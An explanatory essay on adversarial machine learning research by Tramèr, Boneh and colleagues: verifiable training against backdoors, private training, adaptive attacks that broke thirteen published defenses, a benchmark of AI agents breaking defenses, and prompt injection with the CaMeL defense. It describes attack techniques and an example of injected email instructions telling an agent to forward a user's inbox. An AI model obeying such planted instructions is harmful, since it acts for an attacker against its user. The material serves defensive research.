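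### Verifiable training

Working with two Stanford colleagues, Boneh returned to the problem of training, this time without a TEE. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) consider a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects that the company added a backdoor or skipped some of the work. They set aside TEEs partly because a client would lose all guarantees if an attacker extracted the attestation key from even one GPU. The TEE.fail team extracted a processor's key the following year.

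In their solution, an auditor repeats the training. While training the model, the company stores short fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals and combines them into one overall fingerprint. If the auditor's overall fingerprint matches, the training was correct. If it doesn't, the two sides use binary search to find the first interval where their fingerprints differ, and a judge has to rerun only that interval.

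An auditor can check training by repeating it only if honest training gives the trainer and the auditor exactly the same weights, and normally it does not. Different GPU models add numbers in different orders, which changes how the sums round, and the small differences grow over thousands of steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have both parties calculate at higher precision and round the result after each operation. This removes most differences, but sometimes the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded whenever a value is near a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice where the two would otherwise differ.

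This method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and when they fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took the company 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For VGG-11, another image classifier, a training step took about 6 seconds, whereas a recent cryptographic proof system needed 22 minutes for a smaller version of the network.

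Storage is the main drawback. Training ResNet-50 produced at least 91 MB of rounding records per step, so 100 passes through CIFAR-10 would fill about 7 terabytes, even though the model is tiny by current standards. Nearly all of that data is unnecessary, because the auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded choices per step.

A dishonest company could also exploit the records. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can choose how to round the borderline values and pick whichever resulting model it prefers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh argue that the company could not plant a backdoor of its choosing this way, because every such model still comes from the agreed data and settings. They also argue that changing the order of the training data alters a model more than this rounding does. This is plausible, but they leave a full analysis for later. The method provides no privacy, because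 the auditor has to see the data and the weights. Their acknowledgments do not mention Open Philanthropy.

### Private training data

Slalom protects the data that people send to a finished model, but a model can also leak the data it was trained on. Differential privacy limits this leak. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set M of possible models,

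Pr[ A(D) in M ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(D′) in M ] + δ

A small ε means adding or removing one person's record barely changes which model training produces. The usual method caps each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise, which lowers accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, found that the noise hurt deep networks trained directly on pixels so much that an older technique outperformed them. They processed each image with hand-designed filters, which learn nothing from the data, and trained a linear model on the output. On CIFAR-10 it reached 67.0% accuracy at ε = 3, while the best earlier deep network had reached 66.2% at ε = 7.53, a much weaker guarantee. A small neural network trained on the same filtered images reached 69.3%. Even ε = 3 is a moderate guarantee, since one record can change the probability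 of an outcome by a factor of about 20.

The hand-designed features had an advantage because they let a model learn faster, and a privacy budget allows only a limited number of noisy steps. But they also limit accuracy, and the linear model reached only 71.1% even without privacy. Tramèr and Boneh found two ways to exceed that limit. Deep networks overtook the hand-designed features when they had about ten times as much private training data. Features learned from public photographs worked far better, reaching 92.7% at ε = 2. Later research has mostly followed this second approach, and *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of large gains from models pretrained on public data. It also offers a theoretical explanation, proving that private training needs a stronger signal relative to the irrelevant variation in the data than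 ordinary training does. The proof covers a two-layer network and omits the cap on each example's influence, so it supports the 2020 finding but doesn't fully explain it.

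## Testing defenses, from Stanford to ETH Zurich

Slalom's integrity check and differential privacy both have proofs that bound what any attacker can achieve. Most defenses against adversarial examples have only test scores, which gradient masking can inflate even when the defense is weak.

Against a fixed set of attacks, a weak defense of this kind often scores as well as a robust one. People who design a defense know the set in advance and can adjust their design until the score looks good, without noticing that they have only stopped those particular attacks from working. An adaptive attack is designed for the defense being tested. The attacker reads the code, works out why the standard attacks would fail, and builds one meant to succeed. If it fails, the defense may still be weak, but someone has at least looked for its particular weakness.

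### Thirteen published defenses

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted the need for adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no one tested defenses adaptively in 2017, but about a third of new defenses had such a test in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. Tramèr, who was still at Stanford, wrote the paper with Nicholas Carlini of Google, Wieland Brendel of the University of Tübingen and Aleksander Mądry of MIT. To find out whether the better tests had led to defenses that worked, they attacked thirteen defenses and broke all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model with no defense.

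Each of the thirteen defenses had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. The team wanted each to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, it took only one. Because the team did not choose the defenses at random, its results cannot be used to estimate what share of published defenses fail. But it reported on every defense it had initially selected, so it did not keep only the easy targets. Before submitting the paper, it also contacted the developers of every defense. One group never replied, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

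Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr's group suspected that earlier attack papers had contributed to this problem, because those papers usually showed only the final attack, not how it was found. So the group also described its own first guesses and failed attempts.

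Their main advice was to keep the attack simple. One defense combined three neural networks, four scores, random sampling and a detector, and standard attacks had mostly failed against it. The team tried thousands of random changes to each image, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50%. This worked because the sampling was so noisy that the model got even an unaltered image wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the model misclassified it. More sampling would fix this but make the model slower.

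They also advised attacking the whole defense, including any step that processes the image before it reaches the network, but leaving out steps that only hinder the attack. One defense passed its output y through log(exp(y)), which equals y but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that step let the attack succeed.

The third lesson is that an increase in the loss an attack tries to raise should mean the attack is closer to success, which was not the case in several of the original tests. One detector added random noise to an image and flagged the image if the network's class scores shifted unusually far. Standard attacks make the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer, and the detector can catch them because that confidence is abnormal. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its class scores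 matched. The detector's designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught at most 17% of the new examples, and none after the team also made the scores match under noise.

### k-winners-take-all

The clearest case is a defense called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest numbers in a layer and replaces the others with zero. An ordinary network instead replaces negative numbers with zero between layers.

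Suppose a layer produces 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and k is 2. The next layer receives (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third number to 0.51, the next layer instead receives (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). With many layers like this, the loss becomes a series of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the plateau the image is on and gives no information about the jumps. This is gradient masking, and the defense's designers intended it.

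They had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with black-box attacks built on a separately trained copy. Neither was a strong test, because the gradients were useless by design and attacks transferred from another model usually succeed less than half the time.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran a gradient attack for 400 steps. The loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then estimated the slope of the whole neighborhood by averaging over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image:

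g(x) = average over δ of [ gradient of L at x + δ ]

Each shift δ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the perturbation budget. The jumps largely cancel out in the average and leave a usable direction. After 100 steps in that direction, these were the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network with k-winners-take-all | Claimed accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
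| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The second row is a worse result than the first because adding the defense removed protection the network would otherwise have had. With multi-step adversarial training alone, a network still classifies roughly half of CIFAR-10 images correctly at this budget. The likely reason for the loss is that the masking also weakened the attack used in training. Many of the other defenses that added adversarial training were also less robust than adversarial training alone.

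Some version of the ideas behind the thirteen defenses may well improve robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues did not dismiss those ideas as worthless. But anyone who claims an improvement needs a strong adaptive test to support it.

### The move to Zurich

Tramèr finished his PhD in 2021, spent a year at Google Brain and joined ETH Zurich in 2022 as an assistant professor. He leads the SPY Lab there. On Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* page, he now mentions the worst-case behavior of large language models when describing his work.

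Open Philanthropy continued to fund Tramèr after its $100,000 gift in 2018. Three later grants to ETH Zurich and its US foundation total $175,000, and each has a much narrower purpose than that gift. One provided $25,000 for Tramèr and his PhD student Javier Rando to run a competition at a 2024 conference on detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training. Another, for $20,000, supports work with Xin Chen on using reinforcement learning to generate attacks on AI agents. Good Ventures lists this second grant without a date.

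The largest of the three was for $130,000 in September 2024, according to Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* (2024). It funded a benchmark to measure whether AI agents can design and carry out attacks that defeat published defenses. Open Philanthropy had asked for proposals to test agents on real tasks with serious consequences, and this was one of the projects it chose.

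### Can an AI agent do the attacking?

The benchmark grant bears on a 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. The lack of a single winning strategy is good evidence that a fixed program can't automate these attacks, but much weaker evidence about software that can read a defense's code and devise a new attack for it. Such software was not a realistic prospect in 2020.

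*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim by measuring how far adaptive attacks can be automated. Carlini and his co-author Tramèr were two of the four people who had said that such attacks could not be automated. The benchmark closely matches the description of the $130,000 grant, although the acknowledgments in the paper's first version name no funder.

To find defenses, the team started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years and narrowed them down to 211 that described sufficiently different defenses and came with code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work. The team got 51 working implementations from 46 papers and added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, which reimplements published ideas in code written to be easy to read.

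For each defense, an agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of those images within the budget. The attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images. A program can check this by counting the errors, so no one has to judge whether the attack is clever.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The team then built an agent that follows the procedure a human expert would use: get the defense running, make it possible to compute a gradient through it, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added a newer model and a combination of several agents in the version published at ICML that July.

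| Attacker | Course defenses broken | Real-world defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 performed almost equally well against the course defenses, which have tidy code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defenses in the messy code that researchers publish. Testing only on the course defenses would have missed most of the improvement.

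Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems, which better coding models should overcome. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real-world defenses running in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. A more interesting failure came later in the process, when the agent never found the right fix for defenses that masked their gradients. The 2020 team had needed the most judgment at that step, as with k-winners-take-all.

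Still, the claim that adapting attacks "cannot be automated" no longer holds as written, because software built working attacks on over a third of the real-world defenses without a person adapting them. People designed the agent's four steps, though, and halving a model's accuracy is a weaker result than the near-zero accuracy reached against k-winners-take-all. Published attacks on some of the defenses might also have been in the models' training data, but this probably didn't help much, since Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the earlier attack paper barely improved its results.

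These scores are old, so the 37% is best read as a minimum for current models. The project's public log of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest model in the ICML results is Opus 4, from 2025. On a different task, attacking language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents invented attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods.

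Even a much better agent could not prove that a defense is robust, so its practical use is to screen defenses. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so researchers can afford to try an agent on their own defense before publishing it.

### Attacks without a budget

Every defense in the benchmark faces a clearly specified attacker, with a fixed perturbation budget and a correct label for each image. Much of the field has since moved to language models, where often neither exists. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this shift has made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

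Rando and colleagues begin with the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Image researchers set this limit because replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog doesn't count as fooling a classifier. Text has no natural limit, since a chatbot that must never give out instructions for a weapon should refuse however the user phrases the request. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, which leaves an attack program without a clear quantity to maximize. Searching for attacks is harder in text too, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. Automated attacks found the worst cases for image models better than people did, but people still did better against language models, they write.

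It is also hard to measure how well a defense works. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model makes mistakes. A defense that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

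Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that the field has moved on from toy problems and that real ones are messier. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true in general, but reply that it describes typical attacks, while security depends on the worst one. The reply is fair, but their paper's title denies any progress at all, and making attacks rarer and harder is worth something even if a determined attacker still succeeds. Their more useful proposal is for researchers to say whether they are exposing a real vulnerability or trying to understand the science, and in the second case to choose a problem narrow enough to measure.

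The worry about weak tests was well founded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that 12 well-known defenses for language models failed completely or largely under adaptive testing.

### CaMeL

Prompt injection is one of the few language-model attacks with a fairly clear definition of success. Someone plants instructions in an email or a web page, and an AI agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. If the instructions are to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, anyone can check whether the agent did so.

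CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, including Tramèr, does not try to train a model to recognize such text. It assumes that the text may fool the model and limits what can happen next. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the time of Friday's meeting in an email and add it to the calendar. The system handles the request in three stages:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the email, extracts the time and creates the calendar entry.
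2. A second model reads the email and returns the time. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every action, it checks that data against a security policy.

An instruction in the email to forward the inbox has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that read the email cannot add one. The policy covers subtler attacks, such as planted text that supplies the attacker's address when the user has asked the assistant to send a file to an address mentioned in the email. The interpreter would have a record that the address came from an untrusted email, and a suitable policy would stop the message or ask the user first. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary sandboxing, which restricts the types of action a program may take.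 A sandbox that allows email will also allow a plausible-looking email that contains stolen data.

CaMeL is one of several systems that enforce security outside the model. According to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, several of these systems are reported to allow almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark Tramèr helped build, made up of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. Given what happened to the thirteen image defenses, a good score on a known benchmark is weak evidence of security. A better reason to trust CaMeL is that persuading the model that reads the email doesn't give an attacker any new actions. An adaptive attacker would have to attack the policy or the interpreter instead, and people can inspect both line by line, unlike a neural network.

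Even with this protection, planted text could make the second model return the wrong meeting time, and a policy that lets emails supply calendar times would not block the error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also points out that Python features such as exceptions and dynamic typing make it hard to analyze how information flows through a program, which makes guarantees harder to establish. It recommends a purpose-built language with simpler loops and conditions.

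CaMeL also makes an assistant less convenient to use. Someone has to write a policy for each tool, and a strict policy will block legitimate requests or keep interrupting the user, while a loose one will let attacks through. The design also suits some requests much better than others. "Add Friday's meeting to my calendar" is easy to plan before reading the email, but "do whatever my manager's email asks" is not, because the user has asked the assistant to take instructions from text that CaMeL treats as untrusted.

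Tramèr is still working on this problem with money from another funder, Schmidt Sciences. Its *Florian Tramèr* page describes a project to design guardrails against prompt injection and a formal programming framework to standardize them.
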